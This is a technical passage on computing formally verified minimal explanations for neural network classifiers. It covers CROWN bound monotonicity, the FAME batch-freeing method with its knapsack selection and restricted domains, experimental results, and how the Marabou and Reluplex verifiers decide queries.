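In a single query, a better verifier can free a feature that a weaker one cannot. The final explanation is not necessarily shorter, because freeing that feature can make it impossible to free others later in the run.

In the three-feature example, the decision holds for exactly five free sets: the empty set, {1}, {2}, {3} and {2, 3}. Suppose a weaker verifier certifies all these except {1}. Both runs below visit the features in the order 1, 2, 3.

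| Feature | Run with the exact verifier | Run with the weaker verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | proves {1}, so 1 becomes free | can't decide {1}, so 1 stays fixed |
| 2 | finds a counterexample for {1, 2}, so 2 stays fixed | proves {2}, so 2 becomes free |
| 3 | finds a counterexample for {1, 3}, so 3 stays fixed | proves {2, 3}, so 3 becomes free |
| Explanation | {2, 3} | {1} |

The run with the weaker verifier finds the minimum explanation, while the run with the exact verifier does not. The exact verifier correctly proves that feature 1 can be freed, but freeing it makes it impossible to free the other two. The weaker verifier fails to prove this, so its run keeps feature 1 and can free the other two.

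The difference can be as large as the input allows. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, pixels 2 to 784 can safely vary together, and pixel 1 can safely vary alone but not with any other pixel. With an exact verifier, an algorithm that tests the pixels in order from 1 to 784 frees pixel 1 and keeps the other 783. If the verifier's only failure is that it cannot prove pixel 1 can safely vary alone, the same algorithm keeps pixel 1 and frees the rest.

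This is luck, and a missed proof can just as easily make the explanation longer, as it did in the order 3, 2, 1. The minimality gap of an explanation therefore can't be determined by comparing its size with that of an explanation from a separate run. In some of Boumazouza and colleagues' experiments, explanations certified by CROWN alone were on average smaller than exactly minimal ones from VeriX+, a successor to VeriX, although the two programs also searched differently. To measure the gap, one has to start the exact verifier from the weaker verifier's explanation, so that it can only remove features or leave the set as it is.

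It can also be unclear which of two verifiers is weaker. CROWN usually gives tighter bounds than intervals, but *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) examines networks for which intervals are tighter. On an image classifier trained to suit interval bounds, intervals gave an average lower bound of 2.13 on the margin. CROWN's backward pass, with interval bounds for the hidden units, gave −12.0 with the usual slope rule and 2.15 with lines chosen so that they are never looser than the intervals. Each method may certify free sets that the other cannot. A program can soundly run both and accept a proof from either.

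### Verifiers that are not monotone

A verifier is *monotone* if, whenever it certifies F, it also certifies every subset of F. Complete verifiers are monotone because their answers are always correct and sufficient explanations have the superset property. The weaker verifier in the last example is also monotone, since it certifies {2, 3} and each of its subsets.

Interval bounds are also monotone. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, explain that shrinking the box of inputs never enlarges the box of outputs that interval arithmetic computes. They then use a single ReLU to show that CROWN lacks this property. When the unit's input lies in [−3, 2], the negative side is longer, so CROWN gives the lower line a slope of 0 and gets a lower bound of 0. When the input lies in the smaller range [−1, 2], the positive side is longer,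 so CROWN switches to a slope of 1 and the lower bound drops to −1. The smaller range gets a looser bound because CROWN picks the line by area rather than by its effect on the final bound.

The same switch can mislead the deletion loop. Consider a network with two pixels and the margin

m = 0.3 + ReLU(z) − 0.9z, where z = −0.5 + 20·(d₁ + d₂).

Here d₁ and d₂ are the changes in the two pixels' brightness. Both pixels start at 0.02 and the radius is 0.05, but suppose brightness can't fall below 0. Each pixel can then drop by 0.02 or rise by 0.05, which lowers z by up to 0.4 or raises it by up to 1.0. The margin is 0.3 − 0.9z for negative z and 0.3 + 0.1z for positive z, so it never falls below 0.3 and the decision is safe.

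CROWN replaces ReLU(z) with its lower line and gets the following bounds.

| | One pixel free | Both pixels free |
|---|---|---|
| Range of z | [−0.9, 0.5] | [−1.3, 1.5] |
| Slope of the lower line | 0 | 1 |
| Linear lower bound on the margin | 0.3 − 0.9z | 0.3 + 0.1z |
| Its value at the original input | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Most that each free pixel can subtract | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| Lower bound over all permitted inputs | −0.15 | 0.17 |

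CROWN can't certify the removal of either pixel alone, but it can certify the removal of both together. The deletion loop tries to remove pixel 1, then pixel 2, fails both times, and returns both pixels as the explanation. This explanation is minimal relative to CROWN by definition, since CROWN can't certify the removal of any single feature, even though it can certify that the empty set is sufficient.

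Clipping at zero brightness matters in this example. In an unclipped ball, the range of a first-layer unit's input stays centred on its original value as more features become free. The rule then gives the same slope whenever the unit is unstable, so CROWN is monotone for networks with a single ReLU layer. Units in deeper layers lack this symmetry, so their slopes can switch even without clipping.

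The switch comes from the slope rule, not from linear bounds in general. With a slope of 0.9, the z terms in the example cancel and the bound is 0.3 for every free set. A verifier that always uses the best possible slopes is monotone. Slopes that work for a large free set are also valid for a smaller one, where narrower ranges can only tighten the upper lines, so the best bound can't get worse. But α-CROWN finds its slopes by a gradient search that may stop before reaching the best ones, so its certificates need not be monotone in practice. A complete verifier with a time limit isn't guaranteed to be monotone either, because it may finish a large query and run out of time on a smaller one.

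If a verifier isn't monotone, one pass also may not be enough. Suppose we change the second pixel to start at brightness 0 and have a weight of 10 instead of 20. It can now raise z by up to 0.5 but can't lower it. The loop tests pixel 1 first, gets −0.15 as before, and keeps it. With only pixel 2 free, z stays between −0.5 and 0, so the ReLU is always off and the bound is exact at 0.3. The loop frees pixel 2 and returns pixel 1. But with both pixels free, z lies in [−0.9, 1.0], the slope switches to 1, and the bound is 0.21, so CROWN would certify freeing pixel 1 if the loop tested it again.

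So a single pass with CROWN may return an explanation that is not even minimal relative to CROWN. To fix this, the loop can retry the rejected features each time it frees another one. Boumazouza and colleagues do this in the last step of FAME, which restarts its scan after every success and stops only when a full scan frees nothing. In the worst case this takes n(n + 1)/2 queries for n features, which is 307,720 for an MNIST image, compared with 784 for a single pass. They expect the number to be much closer to linear in practice, because early scans certify many of the features.

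### Why the bounds must change for joint freeing to help

Boumazouza and colleagues give their own example of two features that a verifier can certify only together. They work with an upper bound on how far a rival's score can exceed that of the predicted class. Let b be the value of this bound at the original input, and let c₁ and c₂ be the most that features 1 and 2 can add to it. The verifier certifies a free set if the total is at most zero. In their example,

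b + c₁ > 0, b + c₂ > 0, but b + c₁ + c₂ ≤ 0.

If these are the same three numbers throughout, the example is impossible under the paper's definitions. Subtracting the first inequality from the last shows that c₂ would have to be negative. But the paper defines each cᵢ as the larger of two nonnegative products: the positive part of the feature's weight times its largest upward movement, and the negative part times its largest downward movement. Freeing a feature can't reduce the rival's worst-case lead, because the feature can keep its original value.

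With one fixed set of linear bounds, the certificate is therefore monotone. If a batch of features fits within the available margin, so does every subset of it, so testing features one at a time can't miss a batch that would have passed. This also holds with several rivals, because each feature uses a non-negative amount of the margin against every rival.

The effect does occur when the program computes new bounds for each free set, as FAME's last step does, because b and the costs then change between queries. In the two-pixel example, freeing the second pixel lowers the bound at the original input from 0.75 to 0.25, but it also cuts the cost of each pixel from 0.9 to 0.04, which more than offsets this. The bounds computed with both pixels free are also valid when only one is free, so a program could keep and reuse them. They give 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, which certifies the pixel that CROWN rejected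 using bounds computed for that pixel alone.

Boumazouza and colleagues' conclusion about their procedure is therefore correct even though their inequalities are not. The final scan guarantees that CROWN can't certify freeing any one additional feature, but a larger certified free set may still exist. They claim that no larger set exists only under the condition that the step that frees features in batches always finds the largest certifiable batch.

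### Removing one feature and removing several

Researchers often call a set locally minimal if no single element can be removed, and subset-minimal if no group of elements of any size can be removed. Subset-minimality is the stronger property.

Local minimality and subset-minimality can differ when the property isn't monotone. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives a simple example, the property of having an odd number of elements. A set of three elements has this property. Removing any one element leaves two, an even number, so the set is locally minimal. But removing two elements leaves one, which is odd, so the set is not subset-minimal.

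*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) draws the same distinction for a different kind of explanation, circuits, which are small sets of a network's internal components that reproduce the behaviour of the whole. In the paper's toy example, the network combines its components by exclusive or, and its output equals the input x₂. One circuit has three components, which compute x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the circuit is correct. Removing any one component makes it wrong, but removing both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with a single component.

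Hadad and colleagues prove that one greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if the test for a faithful circuit is monotone. If it is not monotone, repeated passes guarantee only local minimality, and the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components. In infinitely many cases, the result is not subset-minimal.

Their theorem also applies to input features. In the exclusive-or example, the property itself isn't monotone. The sufficiency of an explanation is always monotone, but CROWN's answers about it are not always. Proving that a property is monotone therefore doesn't justify a single pass unless the verifier's answers are also monotone, which an incomplete verifier may not guarantee.

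The same caution applies to QuickXplain, a faster divide-and-conquer alternative to the deletion loop that tests whole groups of features at a time. VeriX+ uses an adapted version. *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020) proves the algorithm correct for monotone properties, so the proof doesn't cover a run with a verifier like CROWN. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban define their own verifier-relative explanations and call the certified free set "inclusion-maximal", but their formula rules out only adding a single feature. These conditions are equivalent for a monotone verifier but can differ otherwise.

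It is unclear how often this matters for neural networks, but there is some evidence from a related problem. A probabilistic explanation guarantees only that the decision holds with at least a chosen probability when the free features vary at random. Fixing another feature can lower that probability, so this property isn't monotone, and *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) notes that locally minimal sets need not be subset-minimal. In the experiments of *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), however, most locally minimal sets were also subset-minimal. CROWN's bounds fail to be monotone for a different reason, so this result is only suggestive here.

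Checking subset-minimality directly is rarely feasible. With a verifier that isn't monotone, a program would have to test every group of features in the explanation, which takes about 10⁶⁰ queries for 200 features. This search is unnecessary if every feature in a certified explanation has a witness. The explanation is then exactly minimal, so by the superset property no proper subset of it is sufficient, and no sound verifier, monotone or not, could certify removing any group of its features.

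## Searching for an explanation with relaxed bounds alone

A loop that frees one feature at a time with CROWN computes new bounds once per feature, or 784 times for an MNIST image, and uses only a yes or no result each time. The linear bound behind that result also shows how much each feature can reduce the margin. FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, uses these amounts to free features in batches. Its first phase needs no exact verifier and aims for an explanation that is minimal relative to CROWN.

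### Why separate answers don't add up

In the three-feature example, features 1 and 3 were each safe to free alone but not together. The same can happen in a linear classifier, which a verifier can analyze exactly. Suppose a rival class trails the predicted class by 10 points, and freeing feature 1 can reduce the gap by at most 7 points and freeing feature 2 by at most 6. Freeing both can shift the scores by 13 points, which is enough to change the decision.

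A verifier that returns only "proved" or "not proved" would prove both single-feature queries without returning the 7 or the 6. It can also test a whole batch with one query, but the program must first choose that batch from the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Earlier methods ordered the features and tested consecutive groups. Boumazouza and colleagues object that this is circular, because a good order requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to show. They use the linear bound both to choose a batch and to certify it.

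### The batch certificate

Let p be the predicted class and i a rival. CROWN gives a linear upper bound on the rival's lead, valid for every input x′ in a chosen domain Ω:

fᵢ(x′) − fₚ(x′) ≤ vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼx′ⱼ.

This is the lower bound on the margin with its sign reversed. The baseline bᵢ is the value of the bound at the original input x:

bᵢ = vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ.

If bᵢ is negative, −bᵢ is the budget that the free features may use up before rival i might overtake. The cost of feature j is the most that it can add to the bound. Let lⱼ and hⱼ be the lowest and highest values that the feature takes in Ω. Then

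cᵢⱼ = max { wᵢⱼ⁺(hⱼ − xⱼ), wᵢⱼ⁻(lⱼ − xⱼ) },

where w⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and w⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. If the feature can move by ε both ways, its cost is ε|wᵢⱼ|. If Ω excludes brightness below 0, a black pixel can only get lighter, so it costs nothing against a rival for which its weight is negative. Because the formula needs only lⱼ and hⱼ, it also works for a categorical feature encoded as zeros and ones.

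For a set A of features, the batch certificate is the worst total over all rivals:

Φ(A) = max over i ≠ p of ( bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ), where the sum runs over the features j in A.

If Φ(A) ≤ 0, no rival can overtake the predicted class when all the features in A vary together. To see this, take any input x′ in Ω that differs from x only in A. The features outside A contribute the same amount to the bound as they do at x, so

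fᵢ(x′) − fₚ(x′) ≤ bᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼ(x′ⱼ − xⱼ) ≤ bᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼ ≤ Φ(A) ≤ 0,

with both sums over A. The first step uses the soundness of CROWN, and the second uses the fact that no feature can add more than its cost. The argument adds up the worst cases of all the features in A, so it covers every way in which they might act together.

The condition Φ(A) ≤ 0 allows a tie, where the margin is zero, so the test should be Φ(A) < 0. The two conditions differ only when the bound is exactly zero.

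If Φ is negative for the set of all features, the empty set is a sufficient explanation. If some bᵢ is positive, the program can't free any features.

### Choosing the largest batch

The shortest explanation that these bounds can certify comes from the largest set A that fits every rival's budget. Let yⱼ be 1 if the program frees feature j and 0 otherwise. The problem is then to

maximize Σⱼ yⱼ, subject to Σⱼ cᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ −bᵢ for every rival i.

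This is a knapsack problem in which all items have the same value, but each item has a separate weight for every rival class. With only two classes, there is a single capacity, and the solution is to free features from lightest to heaviest until the next one would exceed it. No other set can be larger, because replacing a feature with a heavier one never makes room for another.

With more than two classes, a feature can use little of the budget for one rival class and much of the budget for another, and finding the optimum is NP-hard. An integer programming solver can find it for moderate sizes, but Boumazouza and colleagues mostly use a greedy rule. The program scores each feature by the largest fraction it would use of any rival's budget. It then tries the features from the smallest score to the largest, adding each one that still fits and skipping the rest.

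Their example has two rivals, with budgets of 10 and 20, and three features.

| Feature | Share of rival 1's budget | Share of rival 2's budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 8/20 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7/10 = 0.7 | 4/20 = 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 0.3 |

The rule picks feature 3 first because it has the lowest score. Adding feature 1 next brings the total costs to 5 and 11, which are within both budgets. Adding feature 2, the only one left, would raise them to 12 and 15 and exceed the first budget. Feature 2 therefore stays fixed, and {1, 3} is the largest possible batch.

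The greedy rule can also miss the optimum. Suppose both budgets are 10 and the three features use (5, 5), (6, 0) and (0, 6) of them. The first has the lowest score, so the rule frees it, and then neither of the others fits. The best batch is the other two. Such a choice makes the explanation longer, but the certificate still ensures that it is sufficient.

One bound computation can free many features on a small network. *Leveraging Verification to Enhance Formal Explainable AI for Neural Networks* (Boumazouza, 2025) gave early results for batch freeing. On an Airbus model that predicts stress from 216 load values, a single call to the incomplete verifier freed 176 inputs on average, and the number of calls per explanation fell from 99 to 3. On MNIST, one call freed 286 of 784 pixels, but the number of calls only fell from 583 to 304.

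### Letting only a few features vary

The obvious domain for the first bound is the full ball, in which every feature may vary. This domain also gives the loosest bounds, which can be too loose to free even one feature.

FAME therefore also uses a domain Ωᵐ in which any set of up to m features may differ from their original values. Xu and colleagues had bounded text classifiers under a similar limit, where an attacker may replace at most a few words with synonyms. For pixels, the largest value of a linear bound on Ωᵐ is its baseline plus the m largest increases that individual pixels can contribute, whereas on the full ball it is the baseline plus the increases from all pixels.

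*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) gives an example of a network with three inputs, of which at most two may change. One hidden unit has an input of 3.95, which the three inputs can lower by 1.4, 3 and 11.55. Subtracting all three reductions gives a lower bound of −12, while subtracting only the two largest gives −10.6. Using the tighter bound in the later layers raises the lower bound on the output from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output can't be negative.

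Like a smaller radius, the smaller domain narrows the ranges of the ReLUs' inputs, so CROWN's lines usually fit more closely. This can lower both the baseline and the costs, so features that did not fit the budget under the loose bounds may now fit.

The certificate on Ωᵐ is valid only for batches of at most m features, because the bounds don't cover inputs where more than m features change. Increasing m allows larger batches but loosens the bounds, which may become too loose to certify any. FAME therefore tries every m from 1 to the number of fixed features and keeps the largest batch it finds.

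A network with one ReLU and 110 pixels illustrates the trade-off. Let the rival's lead be

ReLU(z) − z − 0.52,

where z is originally 1. Each of 100 weak pixels can move z up or down by 0.01, and each of 10 strong pixels can move it by 0.3. While z is positive, the lead is −0.52. The rival overtakes only if z falls below −0.52, which requires a total drop of more than 1.52. All the weak pixels and one strong pixel can lower z by only 1.3, so an exact verifier could free these 101 pixels together. No larger set is safe.

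| Most pixels that may vary (m) | Range of z | Baseline b | Cost of a weak pixel | Pixels freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | [0.1, 1.9] | −0.52 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | [−0.8, 2.8] | −0.12 | 0.0022 | 6 |
| 7 | [−1.1, 3.1] | 0.03 | 0.0026 | 0 |
| 110 | [−3, 5] | 0.98 | 0.0038 | 0 |

With the full ball (m = 110), CROWN can't free any pixels. The best choice is m = 6, which frees six weak pixels. At m = 7 the baseline is already positive, because the domain includes inputs in which seven strong pixels change at once. The bounds have to cover these inputs even though the program would not free seven strong pixels.

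Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested three image classifiers, comparing ordinary bounds with bounds that use the limit on the number of changed pixels. They drew 500 random sets of pixels for each size up to 200 and checked how often each method could prove that changing a few pixels from the set was safe. The bounds that used the limit always succeeded at least as often as ordinary bounds, and in many cases more often, especially with a low limit or a large set.

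Limiting how many pixels can change doesn't always make the bounds tight enough. When any one pixel in the image could change to any brightness, their method certified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network, but none of 94 for the largest convolutional one. Linear bounds that hold for every one-pixel change must also hold over the convex hull of those changes, which includes images where many pixels change slightly. The changes in FAME's experiments are much smaller, so these counts don't apply directly, but they suggest that network size is an obstacle even at m = 1.

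### Recomputing the bounds after each batch

After freeing a first batch A, FAME computes new bounds on a domain Ωᵐ(x; A), in which the features in A and at most m others may vary within the radius. This domain is much smaller than one in which any |A| + m features may vary, because all but m of the varying features are already specified. Each round again tries every m and adds the largest new batch to A. The recursion stops when no value of m gives a batch.

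In the 110-pixel network, the first round frees six weak pixels. In the second, these six and any six others may vary, so z ranges over [−0.86, 2.86]. The baseline is −0.09 and the twelve weak pixels add about 0.03 to it in total, so the program can free six more. If any twelve pixels could vary, all ten strong ones might be among them, and the baseline would be 0.49. The third round brings the total to 18 and the fourth to 23. Later rounds free the remaining weak pixels and then one strong pixel, for a total of 101, the same number as with an exact verifier.

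The deletion loop with CROWN would also reach 101 on this network if it visited the weak pixels first. Visiting the strong pixels first would free five of them and at most two weak ones, leaving more than 100 pixels in the explanation. FAME avoids this by choosing the pixels that affect the bound least in each round, rather than following a fixed order.

*FocusBranch* (2026) uses a similar domain to verify networks against attacks on a few pixels. Deng, He and colleagues choose a set of focus pixels and limit how many pixels outside it may change. They report that narrowing the domain improves the final bound "in practice", although CROWN's slope rule means this isn't guaranteed.

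After the first round, the certificate is sound only if it includes the contributions of all the free features, old and new. The pseudocode in the FAME paper starts each batch from an empty set and counts only the new contributions. Followed literally, it can free too many features. With 101 pixels free in the example, the next round has a baseline of −0.22 and a second strong pixel contributes 0.06, so that pixel appears safe to free. But the 101 free pixels contribute 0.24, so the rival can lead by 0.08 once the second strong pixel is also free. The pseudocode's size check also lets a batch grow to m + 1 features, one more than the bounds cover. The paper's correctness proof applies the certificate to the whole free set, so the implementation may do so too.

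Once the batches stop, FAME tests the remaining features one at a time. Only the features in A and the one being tested vary in these queries, so the bounds no longer have to account for other unknown features. This can free features that the batch rounds missed. This step uses a traversal order, but only for the features that are left. The resulting explanation is minimal relative to CROWN.

### Results on small networks

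Boumazouza and colleagues tested FAME on four networks from the VeriX+ experiments. Two classify MNIST digits, and two classify the ten most frequent kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB, a German collection of colour photographs. For each dataset, one network is fully connected (FC) and one is convolutional (CNN). The radius is 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB. Of 100 images per dataset, the averages include only those whose classification isn't robust when every feature is free.

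The table gives the average number of features in the explanation, with the time per image in parentheses.

| Network | One round, exact knapsack solver | One round, greedy | Iterated, exact knapsack solver | Iterated, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 441.05 (4.4 s) | 448.37 (0.35 s) | 229.73 (14.30 s) | 225.14 (8.78 s) |
| MNIST-CNN | 181.24 (5.59 s) | 190.29 (0.51 s) | 124.9 (12.35 s) | 122.09 (5.6 s) |
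| GTSRB-FC | 236.85 (9.68 s) | 243.18 (0.97 s) | 331.84 (12.28 s) | 332.74 (5.26 s) |
| GTSRB-CNN | 372.66 (12.45 s) | 379.34 (1.35 s) | 322.42 (17.63 s) | 322.42 (7.42 s) |

In a single round, the greedy rule is 9 to 13 times faster than the exact solver, and its explanations are only six to nine features longer. With iteration, the greedy rule is about twice as fast and the sizes are almost the same. On both MNIST networks, the greedy explanations are slightly shorter. The exact solver finds the largest batch in each round, but that batch also determines the bounds for the next round, and a smaller or different batch can allow more features to be included in later rounds.

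Iteration matters much more than the choice of solver. With the greedy rule, it cuts the average explanation from 190.29 to 122.09 features (36%) on MNIST-CNN, by roughly half on MNIST-FC, and by 15% on GTSRB-CNN. These figures include the effect of the final pass over single features, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the recursion. In a separate comparison, runs that limited the number of varying features generally gave smaller explanations than runs without a limit, which supports using the restricted domain.

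On GTSRB-FC, by contrast, iteration increases the average explanation by 37%, from 243.18 features after one round to 332.74. Under the published algorithm, the iterated version should free at least as many features as a single round on every image. The algorithm's first round tries every m, including the one that gives the full ball, and keeps the largest batch, and later steps only free more features.

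The paper doesn't discuss this increase, but it says that when the restricted domains yield no valid batch, FAME falls back on a binary search with CROWN, which gives larger explanations than the same search with an exact verifier. This could explain why some of the iterated explanations are large, but not why they are larger than those from a single round, which did find batches. The program may differ from the published algorithm, or the two averages may cover different images.

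### A deeper network

Boumazouza and colleagues also ran the first phase on ResNet-2B, which comes from a verification competition and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of common objects. The network has five convolutional layers, two fully connected layers, and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past later layers and add it to their output. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples to resist changes of up to 2/255, and the experiment uses the same radius. Each of the 1,024 pixels is one feature, so freeing a pixel lets all three of its colour values vary. VeriX+ with Marabou consistently ran out of time or memory on this network.

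| Part of FAME | Pixels freed on average | Pixels left in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 5.53 | 1,018 |
| Recursion | 476.38 | 548 |
| Full pipeline | 240.84 | 783 |

One round took 50.8 seconds on an A100 graphics processor and freed almost no pixels, because the initial bounds are very loose on a network this deep. The recursion freed 476.38 pixels on average, or 46% of the image, but took 1,935 seconds, about 32 minutes. This is the clearest evidence that restricting the domain and recomputing the bounds can free features that the initial bounds were too loose to free.

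The greedy rule again came close to the exact knapsack solver, which freed 477.76 pixels with recursion. In a single round, the solver freed only 5.37 pixels, slightly fewer than the greedy rule. An optimal solution can't free fewer pixels than a greedy one for the same bounds, so either the two runs differed or the solver didn't always reach the optimum.

The full pipeline freed only 240.84 pixels, about half as many as the recursion alone. The paper describes this pipeline as the recursion followed by "final safety checks and singleton refinement". Singleton refinement, the pass over single features, can only free more of them, so it can't have caused the drop. The paper doesn't explain what the safety checks do or why the number falls.

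The checks may have retested the free sets and withdrawn features that failed. In that case, some of the 476 pixels never had a valid certificate, as would be expected if the program left out the effect of earlier batches. The averages may also cover different images, since the paper reports the final figure for "the full dataset" but elsewhere gives 100 samples per configuration. Until this is clear, 240.84 is the safer estimate of how many pixels FAME can certify as free, which leaves about three quarters of the image in the explanation.

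Boumazouza and colleagues say their explanations are still not minimal mainly because CROWN's bounds are loose on deep networks, and they suggest using α-CROWN instead. They also say that, to their knowledge, their explanations for ResNet-2B are the first formal ones for such a complex architecture. But ResNet-2B has only several thousand ReLUs, and De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban computed sufficient explanations for convolutional networks with about 230,000 ReLUs.

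## How Marabou decides a query exactly

An exact verifier must settle the queries that a relaxation leaves undecided. Marabou, the exact verifier that VeriX uses, does this by treating each query as a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) problem.

A satisfiability solver takes a formula of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and checks whether any values make it true. An SMT solver does the same for formulas built from other kinds of statement, here linear inequalities between real numbers. For example, the formula "x ≥ 1 or y ≥ 1, and x + y ≤ 0.5" has the solution x = 1, y = −0.5, but no solution if x and y must also be nonnegative. One part of the solver picks a side of each "or", and another checks whether the chosen inequalities can all hold together. If they can't, the solver tries another choice. This method suits ReLU networks because a ReLU is an "or" between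 two linear cases. Either its input is at least 0 and its output equals its input, or its input is at most 0 and its output is 0.

### From a query to constraints

To test a free set F, the encoding describes what a counterexample would have to look like:

- Each fixed feature equals its original value, and each feature in F lies within ε of it.
- Each unit has a variable z for its input, which a linear equation ties to the previous layer's outputs.
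- Each ReLU has a second variable a for its output, with the constraint a = ReLU(z).
- The margin over some rival is at most 0.

Only the ReLU constraints and the choice of rival are not linear, and the program can handle the choice of rival with one run per rival. If the solver returns SAT, it has found values for all the variables, and the values of the input variables are a counterexample. If it returns UNSAT, no counterexample exists. The deletion loop therefore frees a feature when the result is UNSAT and keeps it in the explanation when the result is SAT.

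In the two-input example, the query that frees x₂ at ε = 1 becomes:

x₁ = 0, −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1,
z₁ = x₂, a₁ = ReLU(z₁),
z₂ = −x₂, a₂ = ReLU(z₂),
m = 0.4 + 0.5·x₁ + x₂ − a₁ + a₂, m ≤ 0.

### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The direct way to solve such a system is to try every combination of "on" and "off" for the ReLUs and solve the remaining linear constraints. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a procedure that delays these choices as long as it can. The procedure extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and works as follows.

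1. **Solve the linear part.** Start from values that satisfy the equations and adjust them until every variable is within its bounds. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move in a way that helps, this branch has no solution.
2. **Repair a ReLU.** If the linear constraints hold but some a differs from ReLU(z), change one of the two to match the other. This may violate a linear constraint, so return to step 1.
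3. **Tighten the bounds.** Along the way, use the equations to derive narrower ranges for the variables. A ReLU whose input can no longer change sign becomes linear.
4. **Split.** If the same ReLU keeps needing repair, create two branches, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0, and solve each separately.

The solver returns SAT as soon as all constraints hold, and UNSAT once every branch has failed.

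Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network that adds ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), the same two ReLUs as in the example here. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can give an output of at least 0.5. All values start at 0, so the solver raises the output to 0.5, which forces the first ReLU's output up to 0.5. This no longer matches the ReLU's input, so the solver raises that input to 0.5 too, and then the network's input. The second ReLU now has an input of −0.5 and an output of 0, which is consistent, so the solver returns SAT without splitting.

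Repair can't succeed on the x₂ query because it has no solution. With everything at 0, the margin is 0.4, which is too high. Raising a₁ to 0.4 brings the margin down to 0, but then a₁ no longer matches z₁. Raising z₁ to 0.4 fixes this but also raises x₂ to 0.4, and the margin is back at 0.4. After a set number of repairs (five in the Reluplex experiments), the solver splits on the sign of z₁, which is the sign of x₂.

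| | x₂ ≥ 0 | x₂ ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x₂ | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | −x₂ |
| Margin | 0.4 + x₂ − x₂ + 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 + x₂ − 0 − x₂ = 0.4 |

Both cases contradict m ≤ 0, so the answer is UNSAT and x₂ can be free. The relaxation with the best slopes gave −0.1 for this query because it allowed a₁ = 0.5 at x₂ = 0, which neither case permits. Two ReLUs have four on/off combinations, but one split is enough here. When x₂ ≥ 0, bound tightening shows that z₂ ≤ 0, so the second ReLU is off.

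The relaxation gave the same −0.1 when x₁ was free instead. The solver returns SAT for that query, with a counterexample such as x₁ = −1, so x₁ stays in the explanation.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple satisfiable queries with a limit of four hours each, two general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none. Two others solved two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. After splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, it could often settle the rest by bound tightening.

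Its running time still depended heavily on the radius. For one input, proving that no change of up to 0.01 alters the network's advice took 6 seconds, while a radius of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

### From Reluplex to Marabou 2.0

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex with its own linear solver. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes major changes since then. The most important for the comparison with FAME is that Marabou now uses relaxations throughout its exact search. Whenever the search reaches a new branch, Marabou runs a DeepPoly/CROWN analysis with the branch's current bounds and passes any tighter ranges back to the solver. Loose bounds slow the search because they lead to more splitting, but they don't prevent a proof.

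Marabou 2.0 also replaces Reluplex's repair step with DeepSoI, which adds up how far the current values violate the ReLU constraints and searches within the relaxation for values that reduce this total. If the total is zero, every ReLU constraint holds and the values are a real counterexample. In the x₂ query, let v₁ and v₂ be the amounts by which a₁ and a₂ exceed the true ReLU outputs. The margin is then 0.4 − v₁ + v₂, so m ≤ 0 requires v₁ to be at least 0.4, and the total can never reach zero. When the total does not reach zero, Marabou splits on the constraint it estimates affects the total most.

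A split now changes only the bounds of existing variables, whereas adding new equations would force the simplex engine to rebuild its tables. This change cut the engine's running time by more than half.

Users can also run Marabou in several other modes:

- *Split-and-conquer* divides a query into independent parts for several processor cores. By default, it divides the input ranges if there are at most ten inputs and splits on ReLUs otherwise, as it would for an image.
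- *Portfolio* runs the same query on every core with different random seeds, since DeepSoI's search is partly random.
- *Mixed-integer* mode tightens the bounds and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi.

For the last mode, a standard encoding gives each unstable ReLU with input range [l, u] a switch s that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

Setting s = 1 forces a = z, and setting s = 0 forces a = 0. If s can take any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints describe exactly the triangle relaxation. A mixed-integer solver starts from that relaxation and fixes the switches to 0 or 1 one at a time, so it also searches by splitting. Wu, Isac and colleagues include this mode because Gurobi and Marabou's own search do well on different queries.

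Marabou 2.0 was compared with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, including VeriX. With one core and an hour per query, the new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

### Why the worst case doubles with each unstable ReLU

Each split on an unstable ReLU replaces one problem with two, so a query with n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2ⁿ linear problems. If all 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, that would be about 10⁹⁰ problems. Reluplex needed far fewer in practice. For its hardest property, it made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network, and timed out on four other networks.

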